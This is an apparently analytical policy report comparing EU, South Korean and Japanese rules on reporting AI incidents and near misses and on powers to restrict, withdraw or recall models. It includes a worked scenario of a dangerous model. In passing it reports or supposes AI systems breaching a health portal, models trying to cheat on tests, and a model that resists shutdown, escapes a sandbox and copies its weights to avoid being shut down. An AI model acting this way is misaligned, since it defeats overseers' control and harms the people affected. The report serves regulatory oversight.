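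Japan's guidelines recommend that advanced developers follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which includes looking for incidents after deployment and sharing information about them. A careful developer might therefore contact the government on its own initiative. An Australian case from 2026 illustrates what can happen when the company decides what to disclose and when. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

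### Near misses with no victim

The EU's Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, an agent might get past every barrier in its sandbox except the last firewall. Nobody would be hurt and no outside system would be affected, but the developer would learn that its containment had almost failed.

None of the three laws clearly requires developers to report a near miss. In the EU, Article 55 covers only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as involving actual harm. The Code asks signatories reporting a serious incident to include any patterns they have detected that may be connected to it, such as data on near misses. But the AI Office would then receive that data only after the harm had occurred, when it could have served as a warning earlier.

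A signatory may also have to disclose a near miss by updating its model report, if the near miss undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. It must send the update to the Office within five business days of approving it. The signatory decides whether the near miss undermines those reasons, so it could say that the last firewall worked as intended and send nothing. If it has never released the model, there may be no report to update.

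South Korea's draft is ambiguous about whether near misses must be reported. It defines a risk in terms of the likelihood of harm, so on a literal reading, a risk might have materialised once there is a real danger, even if nobody was harmed. The more natural reading is that some harm must have occurred. The ministry could resolve this with one sentence, but BSA's proposal to define accidents by death, serious injury and major property damage would exclude near misses. In Japan, a near miss would not be reportable under the AI Promotion Act, and the government's power to study cases mainly concerns rights that have already been infringed.

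California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to a duty of this kind, because its category for models that deceive their developers to escape control does not require a victim. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition, which take effect at the start of 2027. The category is still narrow. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in met all its conditions, and, according to GovAI, California officials said that it did not reach the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena also argue that the conditions get the order wrong, since a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive until someone investigates, and reports are meant to make that investigation possible.

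GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses. EU aviation law already requires pilots, engineers and others to report certain events that endangered an aircraft, or could have, even if it landed safely. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator that collects them can find a recurring weakness before anyone dies from it. This would be especially useful for loss of control, where it may be too late to act after the first serious harm.

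The main difficulty is deciding which events developers need not report. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and a large developer may run such tests thousands of times a day. If every attempt counted as a near miss, the AI Office's small safety staff could not read all the reports. The rule could instead cover defined events, such as an agent gaining internet access that its developer had tried to block, or a model copying its weights outside their secure storage. Developers could report less serious events periodically and in aggregate, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

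Developers might also look less carefully for incidents if everything they found could be used against them. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give a company some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. The protection would have to exclude companies that ignored the problem after reporting it, or developers could use a report to avoid responsibility for the next incident. Safe harbours would also not help with incidents the developer never notices. Outside researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and under both the EU's Code and South Korea's draft, the reporting deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident.

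## Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider take a model off the market if testing or an incident shows that it is seriously dangerous, and can fine a provider that refuses. South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, can order an operator to stop or correct a breach of the AI Basic Act. Such an order may be enough to halt a service, but the fine for disobeying it is at most 30 million won. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no such power. None of the three governments can get back a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

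### What the measures mean for a hosted model

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Under Article 3, withdrawal means stopping the supply of a system that is still on its way to customers. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both terms come from the law on physical goods. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces the provision on models, uses them without defining them and adds restriction, which presumably means limiting who can use a model or what they can do with it.

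Most frontier models are hosted: they run on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers reach them over the internet. Withdrawing and recalling a hosted model are almost the same, because customers have no copy to return. The developer blocks accounts in the region and has its cloud partners do the same, and every product built on the model stops working there. A restriction could be milder, such as offering the model's hacking abilities only to verified security firms or switching off the tools that let it act as an agent.

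A developer can cut off access to a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce ordered it to do so on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Kroet reports that the order forced the company to cut off all users outside the United States. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

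Withdrawing a hosted model from one region has limits, though. People there may still reach it by disguising their location, and a pathogen that someone makes elsewhere with the model's help can cross borders. A provider could also stop selling a model in Europe but keep using it internally, because Article 93 refers to restricting its "making available on the market". Withdrawal would then do little about the risk of the model escaping its developer's control.

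A sudden withdrawal also hurts people who use the model for good purposes, such as security teams looking for flaws in a hospital's software. Cornelißen advises companies to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk. Few companies will have done this, which is one reason for an authority to try restricting a model before withdrawing it.

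### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can remove published weights from its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, but it usually doesn't know who has copies. It also cannot disable those copies remotely, because they run without any connection to the developer.

Copying takes very little time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the download takes:

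(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

That is a little over two hours. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about two minutes. An authority that acted the day after release would almost certainly be too late.

The developer could ask people to stop using the model, but widely used open licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, and anyone planning an attack would ignore the request. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to order a model-sharing platform or a private person to delete their copies.

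Withdrawal could still help somewhat with a very large model. Loading the trillion-parameter model would take about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would use it through a company that hosts it. If those companies agreed to stop, amateurs would lose the easiest way to use the model, but a well-funded group could still run it themselves. Withdrawal would not have this benefit for a small model that runs on a laptop. The authorities would then have to reduce the danger in other ways, such as getting software companies to fix the flaws the model can exploit, or getting sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders more carefully.

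### What the Commission can request

Article 93(1) lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Article 53, on the basic duties of all providers, and Article 54, on authorised representatives
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
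- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The word "request" is misleading, since a provider that does not comply can be fined. In effect, the request is an order.

The first point does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider never tested its model for biological weapons risks, the Commission could fine it for that breach but could not use the first point to make it run the tests. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation under the second point, or use the third point.

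It is unclear how much evidence the third point requires. Read literally, it requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission would not need an evaluation or a breach. But EU courts require such measures to be proportionate, and it would be odd if the most drastic measure needed the least evidence. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce compliance with the Act's obligations, so a provider could argue that the Commission must first show a breach. The Commission could answer that a recital cannot add a condition to an article.

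In practice the Commission would want solid evidence before it withdrew a product that millions of people use. The best evidence might come from the provider's own model report, where test results could show that the model exceeds limits the provider set. Models that were on the market before August 2025 would be harder to withdraw, because until August 2027 the Commission could hardly base their withdrawal on a breach of Chapter V. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement.

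### Dialogue, commitments and the right to be heard

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure, and Cornelißen expects that it normally will. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

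Commitments can be quicker than a contested order, and the provider knows better than the Commission which safeguards would work. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention fines for breaking a binding commitment, although the Digital Services Act expressly allows them. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments. The provider would then face new proceedings, but perhaps no fine for breaking the commitments.

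Article 94 of the AI Act gives the provider a right to be heard before the Commission requests a measure. It does this by applying Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers products in general. Under Article 18, a company normally gets at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

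The Commission must hold a separate hearing before it can fine a provider. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. A draft from March 2026, which the law firm CMS summarised, would have allowed only 14 days. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file.

### Fines for refusing

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller developers can be fined a larger share of their turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30%.

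For the largest developers, the fine may be too small to force compliance by itself. For a provider that earns €5 billion of its €20 billion turnover in the EU, the maximum fine equals about six weeks of EU sales. If withdrawing its best model would cost more than the fine, the provider would save money by refusing to withdraw it and paying the fine.

The Digital Services Act allows penalties for each day a company fails to comply. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount of a fine, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission might treat continued refusal as a new failure and fine the provider again, though this is untested.

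According to the text reproduced by the European Commission, a provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Because the court can increase the fine, a provider has some reason not to appeal merely to gain time. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

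### Interim measures

Under the procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The rules set no limit on how long the measures can last.

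The legal basis for interim measures against providers of general-purpose models is open to doubt, because the AI Act does not mention them. The Commission created them in an implementing regulation, which it adopted under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Parliament and the Council never granted. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, the legislation itself provides for interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently.

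It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures. To be safe, the Commission might issue an Article 93 request at the same time.

### The recall statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, as more incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in reply to a journalist that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and that providers should get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen, who takes the quotations from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a withdrawal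 only makes sense for a model on the market there.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered any such measure since. By early December it had only sent requests for information, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act sets no timetable for moving from a first request for information to a withdrawal. If a provider had two weeks to answer the request, testers then spent four weeks on the model, and the provider had two weeks to comment and two more to comply, the process would take ten weeks. Consulting the European AI Board, negotiating access or holding a structured dialogue would add to that. In the Hugging Face case, about 20 weeks have passed since the break-in without formal proceedings.

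The Commission has acted at very different speeds under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. But when TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, the Commission demanded a risk assessment on 17 April 2024 and threatened interim measures five days later. The credible threat of a quick order was enough to make TikTok suspend the rewards on 24 April. TikTok promised to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. Such a threat would be less credible under the AI Act until a court had confirmed that the Commission can order interim measures.

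### South Korea's orders to stop or correct a breach

If an investigation shows that an operator has broken the AI Basic Act, Article 40 lets the MSIT minister order the operator to take the measures needed to stop or correct the breach. A suspected breach of Article 32, which sets the safety duties for high-performance AI systems, is one of the grounds for an investigation, so these orders cover those duties.

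It is less certain that an order could halt a service. Article 40 targets the breach rather than the product, so if an operator never assessed its system's risks, the obvious correction is to order the assessment. However, MSIT could argue that offering the system without an assessment is itself the breach, and that stopping it means suspending the service until the assessment is done. Cooley and the International Trade Administration both describe the power as including suspension, which supports this reading.

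The argument would be much weaker against an operator that had completed every step in Article 32 but still had a dangerous system, because the article sets no limit on the remaining risk. The act's article headings, as listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), include investigations and administrative fines, but not withdrawal, recall or emergency suspension.

Article 43 sets a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,500 by the IAPP's conversion, for disobeying an order. An operator with annual AI revenue of 10 billion won, one of the thresholds for appointing a local representative, earns that much in about 26 hours. The ministry could presumably issue a new order and fine the operator again, but it would have to do so almost every day to take away the revenue.

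The grace period weakens the power further. According to the IAPP's opinion piece, ministry documents from 2025 described the planned pause in fines as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". An order can only follow an investigation, and the ministry is deferring most investigations, so orders are also on hold except in cases of serious social harm.

The piece argues that meaningful oversight of AI in South Korea will have to come from privacy law instead. There is some evidence for this. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation, and downloads resumed in April. Existing users could still open the app during the suspension, and anyone could use the website. Italy's privacy regulator achieved more in 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks after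 an urgent order. Both regulators acted over the handling of personal data, so they could not have used the same powers against a chatbot that handled personal data lawfully but explained how to make a nerve agent.

### Other laws that could stop a service in Japan

The duties in Japan's AI Promotion Act carry no penalty, according to White & Case, so officials would need another statute to compel a developer to suspend a model.

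Privacy law is the most developed option. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission can order a company to stop handling data unlawfully, in urgent cases without first making a recommendation. A company that disobeys an order commits a crime and can be fined up to 100 million yen, many times South Korea's maximum fine for AI. However, the law has the same limit as privacy law elsewhere.

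Japan's Consumer Safety Act was designed to fill gaps between other laws. If an unsafe product or service leads to a serious accident and no other statute offers a remedy, the government can recommend safety measures and then order them. This power might apply to a chatbot that encouraged its users to harm themselves. The act is poorly suited to weapons risks, because it protects consumers from what they buy, and the victims of a biological attack would usually not be the chatbot's customers.

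Japan's most useful law against an escaped agent may be the cyber defence law that parliament passed in May 2025. It allows the police and the armed forces to access and disable computers used in serious cyberattacks, including computers abroad, and was due to take effect by November 2026. If an agent were attacking a Japanese power company from a rented server, the authorities could shut down the copy on that server. But the agent might already have copied itself elsewhere, and this power would not let the authorities make the developer withdraw the model.

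### An emergency with harm expected within days

Suppose the police learn on a Monday that a group is using a hosted model to prepare a biological attack and may strike by Friday. They try to arrest the group but don't know who all its members are, so officials ask the developer to suspend the model. The developer thinks the evidence is weak and refuses.

In the EU, the Commission could request a restriction or withdrawal within days if it skipped the structured dialogue, heard the developer afterwards, and was willing to defend the view that Article 93 requires no prior evaluation. Interim measures would need signs of an infringement, which would be easy to find if the developer had never tested the model for biological risks. If the developer had tested thoroughly but missed the danger, there might be no infringement, and Article 93 would be the safer basis.

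The developer might still refuse, and a fine would come long after Friday. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 lets the Commission switch off the model or have internet companies block it. The Digital Services Act provides a way to ask a court for a temporary block, but only against services covered by that Act. Most companies would probably comply, because a successful attack would cause them worse problems than a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

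In South Korea, MSIT would first have to investigate and find a breach, which it could do quickly if the developer had plainly failed to submit its safety results. Companies normally get at least ten days to comment on an order, but general administrative law has an exception for urgent threats to public safety. An order by Friday is possible in theory, but the ministry would have to treat expected deaths as serious social harm for the purposes of the grace period, and the order would work only if the developer cared about more than the fine.

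The Japanese government could only ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a developer with many Japanese customers would find it hard to ignore a public appeal from the Prime Minister.

If the developer is American, all three governments might do better to ask the US government for help, since it showed in June that it could get a company to cut off users across most of the world. If the developer had published the weights, even its full cooperation would make little difference by Friday, because the group could already be running its own copy.

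## One dangerous model under the three laws

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold and five times South Korea's. The company's tests show that the model gives real help with biological weapons and resists attempts to shut it down. It uses the model internally for four months, then sells access to it worldwide from its own servers. The company already sells weaker models in the EU, South Korea and Japan, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

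If the company trains on 100,000 chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run passes the EU's threshold on day 3 and South Korea's on day 29, and ends around day 145. The company uses the model internally until releasing it on day 265. The deadlines below follow the rules as they stand in December 2026.

### Training and internal use

The company must notify the European Commission by day 17, two weeks after the run crosses the threshold. The deadline is arguably earlier, because the company knew from its plans that the run would cross the threshold. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finish its safety framework and five business days to send it to the AI Office, which should have a copy by about day 52. South Korea has no comparable duty to notify, so its science ministry, MSIT, may not learn about the model during training. Japan has no such threshold.

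After the worrying tests on day 145, a signatory may continue to develop or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It might limit access to a small team, add protection against the model copying itself, and decide that these measures are enough. It does not have to send the AI Office a model report until release.

The Office might find out sooner. Once tests show that the model has reached a higher tier of danger, the forecast in the company's framework is out of date. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the company should then send the Office an updated version. An employee could also report the result through the Office's confidential channel.

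It is less clear what the Office could do with this knowledge. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the AI Act does not cover testing and development before that point, so the company could contest a demand for access. The company would have less ground to contest a request about models already on sale. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission set the deadline for a reply, so it could ask for an answer within days.

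Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act has no exemption for research, but a model that only engineers in California use has no obvious effect on the Korean market. California's government might be the first to hear about the danger, because Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Release

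The company must give the AI Office its model report on day 265 or, if it sends a shorter version first, by day 286. The report must compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, which lets the Office see how much the company relies on filters and refusals. It must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, so the Office would learn about the four months of internal use only after it had ended.

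The company could reasonably argue that the weapons risk was acceptable if it filtered questions about pathogens and offered the model's full biological abilities only to vetted laboratories. Its case on shutdown would be weaker, because filtering answers does not stop a model from copying itself. The company would have to rely on monitoring and limits on the model's tools and permissions. If it did not believe these measures made the risk acceptable, releasing the model would break its commitment under the Code.

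Independent evaluators could then check the company's claims. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, so the public might learn about the weapons risk from researchers within a few months.

In South Korea, the model would almost certainly meet all three criteria for the safety duties once it was on sale. The company would have to assess and reduce the risks and send MSIT the results, but the act sets no limit on the risk that remains. Under the first draft of the safety notice, the results would be due three months after the company confirmed that the system was covered. If it confirmed this on the day of release, the deadline would be about day 356. Japan's guidelines recommend that the company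 manage the risks, but ignoring them would not break the law.

### A death, then a refusal

On day 300 the company learns that a user got past the filters and used the model's instructions to kill someone with a toxin. Its first report to the AI Office is due by day 310. MSIT's draft notice would require a report within 24 hours, but the company could argue that accurate instructions are not a "failure of the AI". The 24-hour deadline does not appear to be in force yet.

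The death should allow MSIT to investigate despite its grace period, which has an exception for serious social harm. But the company's safety results would not be due for another eight weeks, so the ministry could not cite a missed deadline. It would have to show that the company had failed to identify the risk or had done too little to reduce it. In Japan, the police could investigate the killing, and the government could ask the company for its test results.

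If the model had instead copied its weights to a rented server to avoid a shutdown, the Code's five-day deadline would apply. The company could still argue that the copying was not a serious incident as the AI Act defines it. South Korea's draft rule might not apply until the copy harmed someone.

Suppose that on day 310 the AI Office gives the company two weeks to provide access to the model, and the company refuses. On the broad reading of Article 93, the Commission does not need an evaluation before it requests a withdrawal. It could give the company ten working days to comment, then request the withdrawal around day 338, ten weeks after release, or sooner if the danger was urgent. If the company ignored the request, the Commission might fine it months or years later. In South Korea, MSIT could order the company to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won for disobeying.

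| Stage | Law | What the company must do | Who would know | What the authority could order, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (days 1–145) | EU | Notify the Commission by day 17; run tests at set points | AI Office knows the model exists | Documents on models already on sale; access to this one is disputed |
| | South Korea | No duty to notify | Probably only the company | Nothing in practice |
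| Internal use (days 145–265) | EU | Under the Code, use the model only if the risk is acceptable | AI Office, if the company updates its framework or an employee reports | As during training |
| | South Korea | Duties doubtful without an effect in Korea | Probably only the company | Nothing in practice |
| Release (day 265) | EU | Send the model report by day 265, or day 286 after a short version | AI Office and outside evaluators | Evaluation, restriction or withdrawal, perhaps ten weeks after a first request |
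| | South Korea | Reduce risks; send results by about day 356 under the first draft | MSIT, once it has the results | Correction of a breach; no set time |
| Death (day 300) | EU | Send a first report by day 310 | AI Office | Restriction or withdrawal, within days if urgent |
| | South Korea | Respond to the accident; report by day 301 if the draft takes effect and covers misuse | MSIT, if the company or the press reports it | Investigation, then correction of a breach |
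| Refusal (day 324) | EU | Provide access | AI Office | Withdrawal around day 338; a fine of up to 3% of turnover much later |
| | South Korea | Allow an inspection | MSIT | Correction of a breach; a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying |
| Every stage | Japan | Cooperate with government measures | Anyone the company tells | Nothing; the government can ask, advise or criticise |

### Changing one fact at a time

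**The company has not signed the Code.** It must still notify the Commission and meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, but most of the EU dates in the table no longer apply. It has no fixed deadline for a model report, no ten-day limit for reporting the death, and no commitment to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The AI Office would have to formally request the test results, and outside evaluators could not rely on the Code for access. Nothing changes in South Korea or Japan.

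**The company publishes the weights.** Any order after day 265 would then come too late to remove the danger, because people would already have copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. A signatory would find this release very hard to justify, because its safeguards must withstand fine-tuning and users could remove the model's refusals. The Code's security commitments would also end once the weights were public, since there would be nothing left to steal. The Commission could fine the company, but the best time to stop it would have been before the release, when the Commission's powers are most in doubt.

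**The company distils the model into a smaller one, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.** It keeps the large model in-house and sells the small one. South Korea's safety duties would not apply to the small model unless the computation used to train the large model counted towards the small model's total. In the EU, the Commission could designate the small model as posing systemic risk, but would first have to find out how capable it was.

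Distillation could also bring the large model under the EU's Act. According to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a purely internal model is generally outside the Act unless it is essential to a product or service. The Commission could argue that the large model was essential to a product because the small model could not exist without it. The company might reply that it had finished using the large model before the product went on sale, or that it had never used the large model in the EU.

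**If the company never releases the model**, customers cannot use it to make a weapon, but its resistance to shutdown remains. A company that never intends to sell the model can argue that it is not the model's provider and does not have to notify anyone. Weil's answer supports the company, while Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Code helps the AI Office somewhat, because signatories' frameworks must take account of the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. MSIT and the Japanese government would probably hear of the model only if it escaped.

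**The company never offers the model in the EU.** Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to expressly exclude EU use in their contracts. The company would also have to close every route that counts as placing the model on the market. Freshfields says these include cloud services and copies on a customer's own computers. If the company did this properly, the AI Office would have little power over it, though a pathogen made elsewhere could still reach Europe. The company's duties under South Korean law would be unaffected, so MSIT would be the only one of the three authorities with any power to give orders about the model.

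### The fine compared with revenue

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is much smaller for a specialised developer such as OpenAI, which reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025 and so could be fined at most roughly $390 million in 2026. The limit is based on the previous year's turnover, which helps fast-growing companies. A company that doubled its revenue every year could be fined at most 1.5% of its current revenue.

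Christoph notes that the maximum fine is also lower than under the EU's data protection law (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%). It is still far higher than South Korea's maximum of 30 million won, which a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue takes in in less than a minute.

A fine of 11 days' revenue would hurt, but it might not persuade a company to withdraw its best model while competitors kept selling theirs. The company would probably worry more about lawsuits, customers leaving after a death, and losing access to the European market.

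### Models that companies withheld from Europe

Companies have often delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived 18 months later than in the United States. Google's AI-generated search summaries came nine months later, and only in eight member states.

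The best data come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU after a 71-day delay, though developers there could use the model through the API from the start.

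GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The data end before the Commission could enforce Chapter V, so they do not settle what will happen now. Still, Chapter V's duties applied for the last ten months of the period, and companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU in the first five months of 2026.

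According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies delayed products to make a political point and undermine the rules. The companies say they were being careful. Both could be true, since a company unsure what a law requires has a reason to wait and may also want voters to notice the delay.

These cases suggest that the company in the example might respond to difficult questions from Brussels by delaying the model's release in Europe. For a hosted model, a delay would reduce misuse by people in Europe and give the AI Office more time, but it would not make the company fix the model. The data protection cases are also weak evidence of how a company behaves when officials think its product could kill people.

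The clearest case of a government getting a frontier model withdrawn is the US order of June 2026 blocking foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

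The order shows how quickly a company obeys a government with real power over it, but it did not protect Europeans particularly well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

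### Whether the laws constrain too little or too much

Critics who find the EU too slow want it to use the powers it already has. The open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its information requests with all its powers, including imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026, as models became dangerously good at cyberattacks and escaped their developers' control. The example partly supports them, because even if the Commission moved quickly after the death, it would not request a withdrawal until ten weeks after release. By then the company would have known about the danger for more than six months.

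The letter also asks the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body might help most if the company never offers its model in the EU, because the Commission can do very little alone in that case.

Others consider Europe's rules too heavy. ACT, an Apple-backed trade association for small technology companies, reports that six in ten of the start-ups and small technology companies it surveyed in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* adds that a third of European developers at small companies had to remove or downgrade features, largely because of requirements on data handling and safety checks, but 60% had made no such changes.

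ACT's figure and GovAI's 11% can both be right because they measure different things. A company that waited for one model could truthfully report a delay even if it got every other model on time. ACT's survey is better evidence of frustration with European regulation in general than of a problem with Article 55. Small companies do not train models with 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties can affect them only through their suppliers. GovAI attributes those suppliers' delays mainly to data protection.

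A study summarised in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* finds that the EU's rules fall short of their aims and are also too heavy to keep up with technology. The rules took years to negotiate and are hard to change but not hard to remove, which the study calls a "rigidity trap". This criticism fits the frontier rules less well than the rest of the Act, because the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new statute and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. It fits the definition of a serious incident quite well, since only the legislature can add loss of control to it.

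The largest developers may not object to all of this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he proposed had become law in Europe in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention. A company that wants outside evaluators can hardly call the EU's requirement for them excessive, but it might still object to how the Commission enforces it.

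South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected the call to slow down. He argued that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could affect their industry, economy and national security, 안 reports. He said South Korea needs both speed, for competitiveness, and safety, for sustainability.

In a December 2025 survey cited by the Stimson Center, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply with the AI Basic Act. One lawmaker proposed delaying the act until 2029. Civil society groups complain that companies face few consequences for breaking it. The Stimson Center recommends phasing in enforcement and raising the penalties.

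The start-ups' difficulties are a good reason to simplify the rules on labelling and high-impact AI, but not to weaken Article 32, which does not yet seem to cover any Korean model. Requiring the American company in the example to test its model properly would not slow any Korean developer, but it might delay a tool that Korean businesses want to use. Bae's argument is therefore stronger against suspending a foreign model than against testing one.

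Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party also worries about falling behind. Its white paper of May 2026 describes a wide gap with other major countries in AI investment, adoption by companies and skilled staff. It argues that the fate of nations will depend on how fast, broadly and safely they adopt AI. The paper proposes replacing the argument over more or less regulation with "designing trust", which combines rules, technical controls and public understanding. The technical controls include evaluating and auditing models, but the Japanese government could not evaluate or audit the model in the example without the company's consent.
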